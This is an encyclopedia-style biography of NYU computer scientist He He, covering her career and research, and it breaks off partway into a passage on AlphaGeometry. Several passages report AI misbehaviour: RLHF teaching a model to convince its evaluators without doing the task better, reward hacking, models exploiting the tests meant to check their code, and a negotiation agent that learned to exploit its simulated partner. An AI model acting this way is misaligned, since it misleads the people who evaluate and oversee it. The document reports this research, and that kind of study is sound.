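# He He: Career and Research of the New York University Computer Scientist

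## He He's career and current position

He He is a computer scientist at New York University (NYU). She studies how language models work, when people can trust their output, and how people can check it. One of her best-known papers, from 2024, presented AlphaGeometry, a program that solves olympiad geometry problems. Another, from the same year, found that training a language model on human approval can teach it to convince its evaluators without getting better at the task. Her co-authors led both papers, which is usual for a professor who runs a research group.

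Her field is natural language processing, the study of programs that handle human language, as in translation, question answering and dialogue. Most of her recent work concerns language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write text and answer questions. She has also worked with reinforcement learning since her doctorate. In this method, developers train a program by trial and error, adjusting it towards actions that earn a higher score, called the reward. The reward is easy to define for a game, such as one point for a win and none for a loss, but there is no such clear score for a summary or an essay. Developers therefore substitute something they can measure, and several of her later papers deal with the problems that result.

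Her family name and given name are spelled the same in Latin letters, and other researchers share her full name. The computer science bibliography dblp distinguishes them by number. She is *He He 0001*, and the other three numbers belong to people at the State Grid Corporation of China, a shipbuilding research institute in Beijing, and Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan. By late 2025, dblp listed 60 conference and workshop papers and five journal articles under her number.

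### Maryland, Stanford and Amazon

Her own list of *Publications* begins with a 2010 paper on recognising rare categories in data, written with Ali Ghodsi, and a 2011 paper on sharpening low-resolution images, written with Wan-Chi Siu. She turned to language during her doctorate at the University of Maryland, College Park, which she completed in 2016. Her dissertation, *Sequential Decisions and Predictions in Natural Language Processing*, dealt with programs that must start answering before they have received all their input.

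Sources differ slightly on who advised her doctorate. The university's record of the dissertation lists only Hal Daumé III, who includes her in his list of past advisees. A short 2017 biography on Stanford University's *He He* page also names Jordan Boyd-Graber. Boyd-Graber very likely was a second adviser, since he co-wrote six papers with her between 2012 and 2016, and the library record may have room for only one name.

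By 2017 she was a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, working with Percy Liang. She described her interests as algorithms that gather information as they go and draw conclusions step by step. She had applied them to grammar analysis, simultaneous translation and question answering, and had recently moved on to dialogue systems.

NYU hired He He in 2018, and she was due to start as an assistant professor in September 2019, according to NYU Computer Science's *News & Events* page. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer on the NYU faculty, welcomed her to the university on X on 5 June 2018, and she replied that she was "Excited to join NYU!" She spent the year before her professorship, from roughly the summer of 2018 to the summer of 2019, at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. She worked there on dialogue platforms, the software companies use to build conversational assistants,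 and dblp gives the location as Palo Alto, California.

### Position at New York University

She holds a joint appointment as associate professor of computer science and data science, according to the NYU Center for Data Science's *He He* page. The latest plausible date for her promotion from assistant professor is December 2025, when the *He He* page of MATS, a research programme in which she mentors, gave the senior title. Copies of the NYU page from April and November 2025 still had the junior one. The promotion could have taken effect some months before December, since web pages tend to lag behind appointments, and her own X profile still read "Assistant Professor" in 2026.

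On 13 November 2025, the Courant Institute (2025) reported that NYU was creating a new school of mathematics, computing and data science under the Courant name, with the mathematician Gérard Ben Arous as its first dean. The school will include an enlarged computer science department and the Center for Data Science, which will become a department with the power to grant tenure. Both parts of He He's appointment will then be in the same school.

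She belongs to three research groups at NYU, according to the biography on Underline's *He He* page, which collects her group's recorded conference talks. The CILVR Lab covers machine learning broadly, including vision and robotics. The Machine Learning for Language Group is closer to her own field. The third is the Alignment Research Group, where "alignment" means getting AI systems to do what the people who build and use them intend.

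She also teaches, and in April 2023 the researcher Jason Wei gave a guest lecture to her class on the ideas behind the rise of large language models. She announced that Hyung Won Chung would lecture two weeks after Wei on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce outputs that people, or a model imitating their judgments, approve of. She has also co-edited the proceedings of three workshops: two on representation learning, in 2018 and 2022, and one in 2021 on dialogue systems that draw their answers from documents.

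In March 2026, He posted an article on X titled "What research looks like with agents". She described giving Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a real research problem and letting it run for hours. She mainly wanted to see how long it could work productively, and wrote that the result surprised her.

### Students and postdocs

In computer science, the first author has usually done most of the work on a paper, and the last author has usually supervised it. By that convention, her role changed quite sharply after 2019. She was first author of two papers that year, one on generating puns and one on correcting for bias in datasets, and of none that dblp recorded from 2020 to 2025. Since she started at NYU, students, postdocs and outside collaborators have led her papers.

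She has shared much of her advising with colleagues, including Kyunghyun Cho and Sam Bowman at NYU. The table lists the main people who completed a doctorate or postdoc with her and where they went next.

| Name | Role, and year it ended | Co-advisers | Next post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trieu Trinh | PhD, 2024 | none | Research scientist, Google DeepMind |
| Richard Yuanzhe Pang | PhD, 2024 | Kyunghyun Cho | Research scientist, Meta |
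| Yanda Chen | PhD, 2024 | Kathleen McKeown, Zhou Yu | Member of technical staff, Anthropic |
| Shi Feng | Postdoc, 2024 | Sam Bowman | Assistant professor, George Washington University |
| Abulhair Saparov | Postdoc, 2024 | none | Assistant professor, Purdue University |
| Chen Zhao | Postdoc, 2023 | Kyunghyun Cho | Assistant professor, NYU Shanghai |

All three doctoral graduates went to companies that build large AI models, and all three postdocs became professors. This pattern may be due to chance, since it involves only six people.

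AlphaGeometry came out of Trinh's doctoral work. Trinh defended his dissertation on the system in January 2024, about a week before NYU's Courant Institute publicly congratulated him on its launch. He He thanked him in a message for "bringing me on this quest", which fits the paper's author order, with Trinh first and He He fourth of five.

Some of the postdocs came through her Maryland connections. Zhao earned his doctorate there in 2022 under Daumé and Boyd-Graber, who had also advised her. Feng had written with her and Boyd-Graber in 2019 about quiz bowl, a trivia contest in which players may interrupt the question once they know the answer. Feng was later the last author of the 2024 study of RLHF. Saparov led several of the group's studies of whether language models can reason logically.

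He He has also worked with researchers who stayed for shorter periods. Hannah Rose Kirk, who visited from the University of Oxford in 2023, led a large collection of human feedback on language models, published in 2024 with He He as a co-author. Javier Rando, who also visited in 2023 and went on to a doctorate at ETH Zurich, co-led a study of truthfulness with Nitish Joshi. Udit Arora was first author of a 2021 paper on detecting unfamiliar kinds of text and left with a master's degree to work as a machine learning engineer.

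She and the NYU linguist Tal Linzen advise Haolin Yang, one of her current doctoral students. Yang studies the internal mechanisms of language models and how to use that understanding to control what the models do, according to the NYU Center for Data Science's *Haolin Yang* page.

### Roles outside the university

The MATS research programme pairs people who want to work on AI safety with established researchers who mentor them through a project. He He's part of the programme runs in New York City and, as she explains to applicants, covers two subjects. The first is reward hacking, in which a program earns a high reward without doing the task its designers meant the reward to measure. The second is how to monitor agents, which are language models that take series of actions so long and complicated that a person cannot easily read through them all.

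She offers her fellows broad directions in the first two weeks, and each fellow proposes a specific project. They settle a detailed plan by the third week. She then meets them for 30 to 60 minutes a week and answers questions on Slack between meetings. She suggests ideas for debugging but leaves the code to them. She asks for strong engineers who have trained deep learning models and know the software for large-scale reinforcement learning. Fellows need to understand reinforcement learning well enough to study how it fails. She used it at Maryland to build better language programs.

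An earlier version of her MATS page listed three papers as representative of the work. Two came from her own group: the 2024 study of RLHF, led by Jiaxin Wen, and *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), which presents a method for detecting reward hacking and has Xinpeng Wang as first author. The third, *ImpossibleBench*, is by other researchers and measures how readily language models exploit the tests meant to check their code.

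Her other outside role is as an adviser to the company Haize Labs, which its chief executive, Leonard Tang, announced on X on 24 October 2025. Tang described her NYU group as working on evaluation, human–AI collaboration, reasoning and scalable oversight, which means methods that help people judge AI work too long or too hard for them to check unaided. She replied that Haize Labs was one of the few "truly tackling the hard problem" of evaluating and overseeing language models, though as an adviser she was not an independent judge of the company.

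The company's products are close to her research. According to AI Engineer's *Haize Labs* page, it builds AI agents for businesses, tests them with simulations and deliberate attacks before deployment, and monitors them in use. One of its tools lets developers combine several language models into a panel of judges. It is uncertain whether she still advises the company. Simplify's *Haize Labs* page, on a jobs site, reports that a firm called Beacon has since bought it and that its team page includes advisers, but does not establish that she is one of them.

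She has also expressed fairly measured concern about AI risk. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, asks researchers why they care about "AI existential safety", meaning the prevention of outcomes that would destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Her answer, on the institute's *He He* page, focuses on more immediate effects. She objects that people often study AI's influence on society, such as on elections or political polarisation, only after the fact, and she wants human wellbeing to be the central aim from the start of the design. She adds that the technology's future course is hard to predict, and that general AI might still need several more "paradigm shifts".

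She wrote that while she was still an assistant professor, and the research she described differs from what she now offers MATS fellows. She discussed systems that fail badly in unfamiliar situations, programs that write factual text, and dialogue agents that cooperate with people. She did not mention reward hacking or the monitoring of agents.

### Honours

NYU lists one award for her, Google Research Collabs, in 2021. Her own publication list also includes the Outstanding Demonstration Award from the 2015 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. She won it as a doctoral student, with Boyd-Graber, Mohit Iyyer and Daumé, for *Interactive Incremental Question Answering*, a program that answers a question while the question is still coming in. Boyd-Graber's curriculum vitae lists the prize as the "Best Demonstration Award".

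Two papers from 2024 received lesser distinctions. Conference organisers select a small share of accepted papers for talks or special notice. NeurIPS chose Kirk's study of human feedback for an oral presentation. The International Conference on Machine Learning gave "spotlight" status to a paper led by Yanda Chen on whether a language model's explanation of one answer helps people predict its answers to related questions.

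## Research at Maryland, Stanford and Amazon

Most language programs of the early 2010s waited for complete input before producing any output. A translation program, for example, read the whole sentence first. In her 2016 dissertation, which lists Boyd-Graber as co-adviser, He studied what a program should do when its input arrives piece by piece. It can wait for more input, which delays the output, or produce output now and risk a mistake.

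She left the existing programs unchanged and added a controller, a second program that decides after each piece of input whether to wait for more or answer. Developers can therefore replace the translator or question answerer without redesigning the whole system.

### Waiting or committing

She treated the controller's task as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model for a series of choices. The state is the information available to the controller, which consists of the input so far and the underlying program's current predictions. The controller's actions include waiting and committing, and the reward scores the result. Each action leads to a new state that depends only on the current state and the action. The aim is to find a policy, a rule that picks an action in every state, with the highest expected total reward.

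The reward has to balance accuracy against the cost of input. For programs that pay for each piece of information, the dissertation expresses this balance as a loss, which is a reward with the sign reversed:

L(s) = α · cost(s) − margin(s)

Here s is the state in which the program stops, and cost(s) is the total cost of the information it has used. The margin is the score the program gives the right answer minus the highest score it gives any wrong one, so a large margin means a confident and correct prediction. The user chooses α. When α is zero, there is no penalty for using more information. As α rises, the program stops earlier and makes more mistakes.

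He mostly used imitation learning, in which a program learns a policy by copying an expert. Learning by pure trial and error would require a large search, since D optional pieces of information have 2^D possible combinations. She could build the expert automatically because the right answers are available during training. In a quiz, for instance, the expert answers as soon as the program's current guess is correct. Learning then becomes an ordinary classification problem, in which the program predicts which action the expert would take in a given state.

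Simple copying is limited because the expert demonstrates only what to do in situations it reaches itself. If the expert always answers during the first sentence of a question, a learner that gets past that sentence has no example to follow and may never answer. In the worst case, the extra loss grows with the square of the number of steps. She therefore used an existing method, DAgger, which lets the learner act, records what the expert would have done in the states the learner reached, and retrains on all the examples collected so far. The worst-case loss then grows only in proportion to the number of steps, provided the expert can recover from a single mistake with little added loss.

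In 2012 she added a method, developed with Daumé and Jason Eisner, for learning from experts that are too good for the learner to copy. Such an expert knows the right answer, so some of its choices look arbitrary to a learner that does not. Her "coach" first recommends actions that are nearly as good and that the learner already favours, then moves towards the expert's choices over several rounds. On three classification datasets, coaching was more accurate than DAgger at lower cost in almost every setting, but it still fell well short of the expert.

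### A worked example from quiz bowl

The clues in a quiz bowl question run from obscure to easy, and two teams compete to interrupt first with the answer. One question in the dissertation, about Albert Einstein, begins with a refrigerator he invented with Leo Szilard. The next clues are a theory of heat capacity and a convention for summing tensors, and the last describes him as the German physicist best known for the theories of relativity.

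After each word, a neural network updates its probabilities for 1,045 possible answers. The controller uses these probabilities to decide whether to wait for the next word or buzz with the most likely answer. The computer gains 10 points if it buzzes correctly and loses 10 if the opponent does. If it buzzes first with a wrong answer and the opponent then answers correctly, it loses 15.

The best time to buzz depends on the opponent as well as on the clues. Suppose that at the heat capacity clue the network gives Albert Einstein a probability of 0.4, and that the opponent will answer correctly if given the chance. Buzzing now scores 10 × 0.4 − 15 × 0.6, or −5 points on average. If the opponent is about to buzz, waiting scores −10, so the computer should buzz first. If the opponent usually waits for the last line, the computer can wait until it is almost certain and average close to +10.

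Because an expert that buzzes at the first correct guess cannot teach this, He and her co-authors used reinforcement learning for quiz bowl, with a network that estimates the future payoff of each action. They added a second network that represents the opponent by the number of questions answered, the average point of buzzing and the error rate. They used about 37,700 questions and records of human players, mostly from an online version of the game.

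Their best basic version averaged 1.29 points per question. The same learning method without the opponent network averaged 0.95, and a program that ignored opponents and buzzed when confident averaged 0.80. The gap was widest against players who waited for the last quarter of the question, where the version with the opponent network averaged 0.56 and the program that ignored opponents averaged −1.97. Even the best version lost points on average to the fastest players. Its overall gain came mainly from the largest group of players, who buzzed in the second quarter.

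### Simultaneous translation and parsing

Like a quiz player, an interpreter must decide when to respond, because the speaker has not finished and the listener is waiting. Differences in word order make this decision harder. The German sentence "Ich bin mit dem Zug nach Ulm gefahren" is literally "I am with the train to Ulm traveled". English needs the verb "traveled" straight after "I", but in the German sentence it comes last.

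In a 2014 paper led by Alvin Grissom II, the controller could wait, commit to a translation, or predict either the next word or the final verb. The reward used BLEU, a standard measure of how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The reward counted the quality of the partial translation after every word and gave the finished translation equal weight, so a good translation received a higher reward if it came early.

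The learned policy beat both waiting for the whole sentence and translating word by word. The test was fairly narrow, though, because it used written text and every sentence ended in one of the 100 most frequent verbs. The controller seldom used its predictions because they were often wrong.

In He's 2015 paper, her team tried a different remedy for translating from Japanese, which also puts the verb last. They rewrote the English translations used for training to bring their word order closer to the Japanese. For example, "We should change the structure and composition of the government" became "The government's structure and composition should be changed by us", which lets the program start translating before it receives the verb. The rewriting rules changed 32.2% of sentences and cut the estimated delay in those from 9.9 to 6.3 words per segment. A translator trained only on the rewritten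 sentences was not significantly better than the original. Training on both versions gave a better balance of speed and quality, and the program dropped fewer verbs.

A dependency parser works out which word in a sentence modifies which. It has the whole sentence from the start, but it is slow to compute features, the clues it uses to score each possible link between two words. These include the words themselves, their parts of speech and the distance between them. In 2013, He, Daumé and Eisner found that computing features took more than 80% of a standard parser's time.

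Their parser first drafts a tree of links using a few features that are quick to compute. For each link in the draft, the controller either locks it in or adds more features. Locking a link rules out every link that conflicts with it, since each word can modify only one other. The parser then redrafts the tree and repeats the process, so it computes the slower features only for uncertain links.

On English, the simpler of two parsers ran 5.6 times as fast with about a quarter of the features, while the share of words it attached correctly fell from 91.9% to 91.7%. The speedup was smaller in some other languages, such as 2.1 times for Chinese. For the more complex parser, a rival method that discards unlikely links early was more than twice as fast on English.

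### Dialogue at Stanford

Her quiz bowl programs already had to reason about another player. At Stanford she moved on to conversation, where the other person's words also provide hints. *Learning Symmetric Collaborative Dialogue Agents with Dynamic Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (He, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2017) describes a task in which two people receive separate lists of friends, with details such as each friend's school and employer. Exactly one friend appears on both lists, and the pair must find that friend by chatting. The team collected 11,157 dialogues between people, and 9,041 of them reached the goal.

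The task is cooperative, but neither side can see the other's list, and people imply more than they say. Someone who asks "do you have anyone who went to columbia?" suggests that they have such a friend. Older dialogue systems filled in forms with fixed slots, which could not capture such hints. Free-form neural systems handled varied language but had no organised record of the facts.

The team's program, DynoNet, combined the two approaches. It stored the list as a graph in which people, schools and companies were connected points. When either side mentioned Columbia, the program updated that point and passed the information to the friends connected to it. It then used the updated graph to write its next message.

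DynoNet succeeded in 87% of chats with human partners, about the same as a hand-written rule-based system at 88%. Partners rated its cooperativeness 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.5 for the rule-based system and 4.2 for humans. Outside readers of the transcripts did not find it more cooperative than the rule-based system. They paid more attention to surface features such as slang and less to whether the program followed the conversation. DynoNet also sometimes made false statements about its friends, which the rule-based system never did.

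In bargaining, the speakers also have conflicting interests. For *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018), He, Chen and colleagues collected 6,682 dialogues in which a buyer and a seller haggled over items from the classified advertising site Craigslist. Earlier researchers had trained one network to choose both the strategy and the words, then used reinforcement learning to get better deals. The network's sentences tended to become repetitive or ungrammatical, because the reward depended on the deal and not on whether the language was natural.

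The team therefore divided the work between three components:

- A parser uses simple rules to reduce each message to a basic move. "How about 150?" becomes *propose(price=150)*.
- A manager looks only at the sequence of moves and chooses the next one, such as a counter-offer.
- A generator finds a sentence that a person wrote for a similar move and context, and inserts the new price.

Reinforcement learning changes only the manager, so it cannot damage the sentences. By contrast, when the team trained a word-level program to get the best price, three sentences made up 81.6% of everything it wrote. When the team rewarded fair deals or long conversations instead, three sentences made up all of its output. People rated the word-level program trained for price 1.7 out of 5 for human-like behaviour, compared with 2.8 for the version with separate components and 4.3 for other people.

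The separation protected the wording but did not produce a sensible strategy. The price-seeking manager learned to repeat its offer instead of compromising, and it reached a deal in only 22% of chats, while people negotiating with each other reached one in 91%. It had trained against a simulated partner that usually gave in after a few rounds, but real people became annoyed. This behaviour resembles the reward hacking she later studied. Another version chose its moves by imitating people and set its prices with a hand-written rule that split the difference. It reached a deal in 75% of chats and scored 3.6 for human-like behaviour.

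In *A Dynamic Strategy Coach for Effective Negotiation*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2019) used the same kind of bargaining data to build a program that monitored a negotiation and suggested tactics to a human seller. It raised sellers' profits by almost 60%.

### Questions in context

She was also one of four equal lead authors on *QuAC* (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018), a widely used collection of 13,594 question-and-answer dialogues with 98,407 questions. Each dialogue paired a "student" with a "teacher". The student saw only the introduction to a Wikipedia article and the title of one section, and asked questions to learn what the section contained. The teacher could read the section and answered by selecting a short passage from it.

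The students did not know the answers, so they could not simply reword the text. In one dialogue about the cartoon character Daffy Duck, the student asks "Was he the star?", which makes sense only after the earlier questions. Of 100 sampled questions, 86 needed such context. About a fifth of all the questions had no answer in the section.

The team scored programs by F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of words in the program's answer that appear in the human answer, and recall is the share of words in the human answer that appear in the program's answer. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum. If the human answer is "assertive, unrestrained, combative" and the program answers "combative", precision is 1, recall is one third, and F1 is 0.5, or 50 points.

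The best program in 2018 scored 20 points below people on QuAC. A similar program had come within 6 points of people on SQuAD, an older dataset of separate questions, so QuAC's conversational format and open-ended questions probably caused most of the difficulty. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) later included QuAC in a broad set of tests for general-purpose language models. *A Survey of the State-of-the-Art in Conversational Question Answering Systems* (2025) describes later work that improved answers by first rewriting ambiguous questions so that they made sense on their own.

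Two other papers from this period dealt with the difference between nearby and distant context. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) shuffled, replaced and removed earlier text to see when a language model's predictions got worse. The model used about 200 words of context, but beyond the most recent 50 it ignored word order and kept only rough information about the topic. In *Pun Generation with Surprise*, He, Peng and Liang (2019) used a similar contrast to generate puns. In a good pun on "dyed" and "died", the word that appears fits the distant context, while its sound-alike fits the adjacent words. Their method produced a successful pun 30% of the time, twice the rate of an earlier kind of neural system.

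### Dataset bias at Amazon

A program can also score well on a dataset by relying on a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the right answer in that dataset but not in general. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) presented a way to train programs to avoid relying on such patterns. The paper lists He's affiliations as Amazon Web Services and NYU.

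Natural language inference is the task of determining whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. In common datasets for the task, words such as "not" often appear in contradictions, so a program can score well by looking for them. Such a program may label "I love dogs" and "I don't love cats" a contradiction, although both can be true.

Their method, DRiFt, first trains a limited model on only the known superficial cues, such as negation words. It then trains a full model on the residual, which is what the limited model fails to explain. The full model therefore learns mostly from examples that the cues predict poorly.

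He and her co-authors applied DRiFt to three strong models on two standard datasets. The models improved significantly on two test sets designed to expose reliance on such cues, and kept reasonable accuracy on the original tests. The method requires developers to know the misleading cues in advance, because the limited model needs a list of them.

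## Research at New York University on reliable and truthful language models

He's next study of dataset bias examined pretraining, a remedy that, unlike DRiFt, needs no list of misleading cues. Developers had begun to pretrain language models on large amounts of general text before fine-tuning them, or adapting them to a particular task. Pretrained models did better on tests designed to make reliance on spurious correlations fail, but the reason was unclear. Lifu Tu led the study, and He did most of her work on it while still at Amazon.

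### Learning from a few counterexamples

*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) begins with a pattern in MNLI, a natural language inference dataset with 393,000 sentence pairs for training. When the first sentence of a pair contains nearly all the words of the second, it usually supports the second. A program that relies on this pattern fails on HANS, a test built from pairs that break it. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" contains every word of "The manager saw the tourists" but does not support it.

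BERT, an early pretrained model, scored 62.5% on HANS. The same network without pretraining scored 49.9%, no better than guessing. The larger version of RoBERTa, which was pretrained on ten times as much text, scored 77.1%.

The explanation was in MNLI, which contains 727 pairs that break the pattern, or about one in 540. The team removed such pairs from the training set in growing numbers, starting with those that shared the most words. Accuracy on HANS fell, and once the cut reached 6.4%, most of the pretrained models were close to guessing. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not cause a similar drop. Pretraining had therefore helped the models learn more from the few counterexamples in the training set, but had not prepared them for patterns missing from it.

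These rare pairs also took longer to learn. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs levelled off after about three passes through the training data, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Developers who stop training when accuracy on ordinary pairs levels off may therefore stop too early.

Some patterns need more counterexamples than others. In a second task, programs had to decide whether two questions meant the same thing, and the hard cases used identical words in a different order, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" Pretraining barely helped, probably because the training set had only 247 comparable counterexamples and the sentences were more complex. Training BERT on related datasets at the same time raised its score from 36.1% to 45.9%. Without the counterexamples in the main dataset, the score with this extra training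 was only 38.2%.

One obvious response is to have people write more counterexamples. In a popular version, workers make the smallest edit to an example that changes its correct label. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* that edited examples helped no more than the same amount of ordinary data.

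Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explained why. In one of their examples, a sentence about a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza, supports the statement that the two children are eating something. A worker changes "eating" to "drinking", and the pair becomes a contradiction. Since only the verb differs between the two versions, a program trained on them learns to check the verb and ignore the rest. It then fails when someone changes "two children" to "three children".

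They also worked out the effect in a simple linear model. Its robust features predict the label everywhere, while its spurious features may stop predicting it in new data. If the edits change every robust feature, the program learns to ignore the spurious ones. If they change only some, the unedited robust features look just as useless as the spurious ones. Write μ for the vector of average values of the robust features, scaled to length 1, and μ₁ for the part of it that the edits change. Under the model's simplifying assumptions, training on edited examples gives a larger error than training on ordinary data whenever

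‖μ₁‖² < (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.77

Edits that cover less than about 77% of the useful signal, measured in this way, therefore do more harm than good.

Joshi and He found a similar effect in real data. They sorted workers' edits by type, such as inserting words or replacing single words, and trained RoBERTa on 1,400 examples at a time. When trained on insertions, the model was 79.3% accurate on other insertions. On single-word replacements it was 67.8% accurate, compared with 75.2% when trained on ordinary data. Including more types of edit in a training set of the same size improved accuracy on a different dataset.

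The edits could also strengthen an existing bias. Workers often created contradictions by adding negation words such as "not", one of the cues DRiFt was meant to counter. On MNLI pairs that contained a negation word but were not contradictions, training on edited examples gave 55.7% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for training on ordinary data.

### Checking summaries against their sources

A program that writes text can also fail by stating things its source does not support. In one example, an article reported the death of the world's oldest person, born on March 5, 1898, and the automatic summary gave that date as the day she died. Standard scores count the words a summary shares with a reference text, so they can easily miss such a mistake.

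Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, proposed checking faithfulness, or whether a summary says only what its source supports, by asking questions. Esin Durmus led the work, most of which the team did at Amazon. FEQA handles each summary sentence in three steps:

- It picks out names and noun phrases and treats each one as an answer.
- A language model writes a question for each answer.
- A question-answering program looks for the answer in the source document, and FEQA compares it with the summary's answer using F1.

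One football summary stated that Dean Marney and Steven Reid could return for a match. FEQA generated a question about who could return along with Reid. The answer based on the source was Ross Wallace, which did not match the summary's answer, Marney, and this lowered the sentence's score.

The team measured how well FEQA's scores correlated with human ratings of summaries from two news datasets. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect match. On the dataset whose summaries mostly copied phrases from the article, FEQA's correlation was 0.32, compared with 0.13 for the best word-overlap score. On XSum, whose summaries are almost entirely reworded, FEQA's correlation was 0.26, and no other measure had a significant correlation.

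FEQA was clearly better than the alternatives, but a correlation of 0.3 is too weak for judging individual summaries. The question-answering program behaved correctly on 78 of the 100 questions checked. It sometimes missed an answer that was in the source, and FEQA took points off when two correct answers were worded differently. Durmus and her co-authors recommended that people still make the final evaluation.

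Their ratings also showed that summaries became less faithful as they copied less. A program can therefore improve its faithfulness score by copying more, which is a problem for anyone claiming to have made summaries more faithful. In *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021), a later team led by Faisal Ladhak and Durmus, and including He, tested for this. They sorted the training examples of Gigaword, a headline dataset, by how much each headline copied from its article, and trained a separate model on each quarter. The team used no special method to make these four models faithful, so the results show how much copying alone can achieve.

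| System | Words copied from source | Human ratings of "faithful" |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter with least copying | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Quarter with most copying | 86.9% | 89.2% |
| Ordinary model, trained on all the data | 76.1% | 83.3% |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% |
| DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% |
| The team's selector | 64.6% | 84.2% |

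Loss Truncation and DAE, two then-recent methods for making summaries more faithful, both beat the ordinary model, but they also copied more. Linear interpolation between the third and fourth quarters gives a faithfulness of about 87.8% for a model that copies as much as Loss Truncation, slightly more than Loss Truncation achieved. With only 200 articles rated, that difference is too small to show that Loss Truncation did harm, but there is no sign that it improved faithfulness beyond the effect of copying. DAE did beat the copying models on a second dataset, of how-to articles.

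The selector chose the summary that copied least among those of the four models' summaries that an automatic checker accepted as faithful. Its choices were slightly more faithful than the ordinary model's summaries and copied much less. Ladhak and colleagues also found that three automatic measures gave higher scores to systems that copied more. They did not test FEQA, so this objection does not apply to it directly.

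### Questions about long texts

In 2021 most language models could process only a few hundred words at once, and most question-answering datasets used short passages. He He joined a large NYU team that built a harder test, *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). Its articles and stories averaged 5,159 tokens (words or word fragments). The team hired 22 writers, most with a background in literature or teaching. Each writer read a whole text and wrote ten multiple-choice questions about it.

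The team then used a time limit to find questions that a quick search could not answer. For each question, five people had 40 seconds to skim or search the text, then five seconds to choose one of four options. Others read the full text without a time limit. A question counted as hard if most of the timed readers got it wrong and the untimed readers agreed on an answer. Half of the 6,737 questions met this standard.

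People answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, and the best model answered 55.4%. On the hard half of the questions, people scored 89.1% and the model scored 46.7%. The model received only about 300 words of the text, which another program had selected as relevant. The same kind of model still scored 43.3% without any text, so much of the best model's score came from the wording of the questions and options.

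The 55.4% score is now mainly of historical interest, because current language models can read a text of this length in one go, which the 2021 models could not. The dataset may also have tested understanding of whole texts less than its makers hoped. *QuALITY*'s careful readers judged that only 26.1% of the hard questions needed a third or more of the text. *L-Eval* (2023), a set of tests for long texts, took 202 questions from QuALITY and reported that most could be answered by extracting paragraphs. QuALITY remained useful for studying human evaluators, who find its texts slow to check, and the 2024 study of RLHF used it for that purpose.

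### How a model might represent truth

Language models learn from text that contains both facts and popular falsehoods, without labels to tell them apart. A model that repeated the most common claim would be wrong whenever a falsehood was more popular than the truth. Yet other researchers had found signs that language models internally distinguish true statements from false ones. In 2023 Nitish Joshi and Javier Rando led an attempt to explain how models could learn this distinction.

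In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that language models learn to recognise kinds of author. Reliable sources, such as public health agencies and established newspapers, tend to agree on facts and write in similar ways. A model that predicts their text well could group them into a "truthful persona". Given a question, it would infer which kind of author is likely to be writing and answer as that author would. The hypothesis covers falsehoods that appear in the training text, not those that a model makes up.

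The first test used Alpaca, a language model trained to follow instructions, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. The team trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to predict whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful before Alpaca had written any of it. The probe reached an F1 of about 65%, which was better than chance but far from reliable. It did no better than chance when given only the standard instruction that came before every question. Something in the question itself, such as its style or a false assumption, therefore helped predict whether the answer would be truthful.

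For the second test, the team fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on others about unrelated facts. An automatic judge rated 39% of Alpaca's answers truthful before this training and 74% after it. In the researchers' own ratings, the share rose from 32% to 58%. Training on false answers cut the automatic score to 10%. Training on two ordinary question-answering datasets brought no improvement, so practice with the format does not explain the gain.

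A shortcut might explain part of the TruthfulQA result. Many of the questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer, as the team acknowledged. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, training on true answers raised the human rating only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered it to 31%, which is stronger evidence of a general change.

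Neither test could show where such a persona comes from, because the team did not control Alpaca's original training text. So they trained small models from scratch on arithmetic written by imaginary authors. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one. If the true meaning was addition and the false one subtraction, a truthful author would usually give 5 for the numbers 3 and 2, and an untruthful author 1.

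In one version of the training data, some authors were right about nearly every operator and others were wrong about nearly every one. In another, each author was right about a different set. A model trained on the first version tended to answer truthfully when imitating a truthful author, even for an operator that author had not used in the training data. A model trained on the second version did not do this consistently, although its data made the true meaning of each operator just as clear. In the first version, probes could also recover both the true and the false answer from the model's internal activity, whichever author it was imitating. The model seemed to compute both answers and then select one. If large language models do the same, fine-tuning might make them more truthful by changing which answer they select, without teaching them new facts.

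The arithmetic data was much tidier than real text, because every equation named its author and truthful authors agreed on almost everything. Joshi and colleagues also did not identify which features make up the persona. A model might be relying on a formal style that usually accompanies truth, which would be another spurious correlation. It could then treat a false claim as true if the claim were written in the style of a medical journal. Joshi and colleagues presented the persona as one explanation that fits the evidence, and did not claim that models had reliably learned what truth is.

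### Geometry proofs

In geometry, a program can check every step of a proof, so a false statement from a language model need not make the result wrong. AlphaGeometry, the subject of Trieu Trinh's dissertation, relies on this. A symbolic engine, a program that applies fixed rules of geometry and algebra, does all the deduction. The language model suggests new points to add to the diagram when the engine gets stuck.

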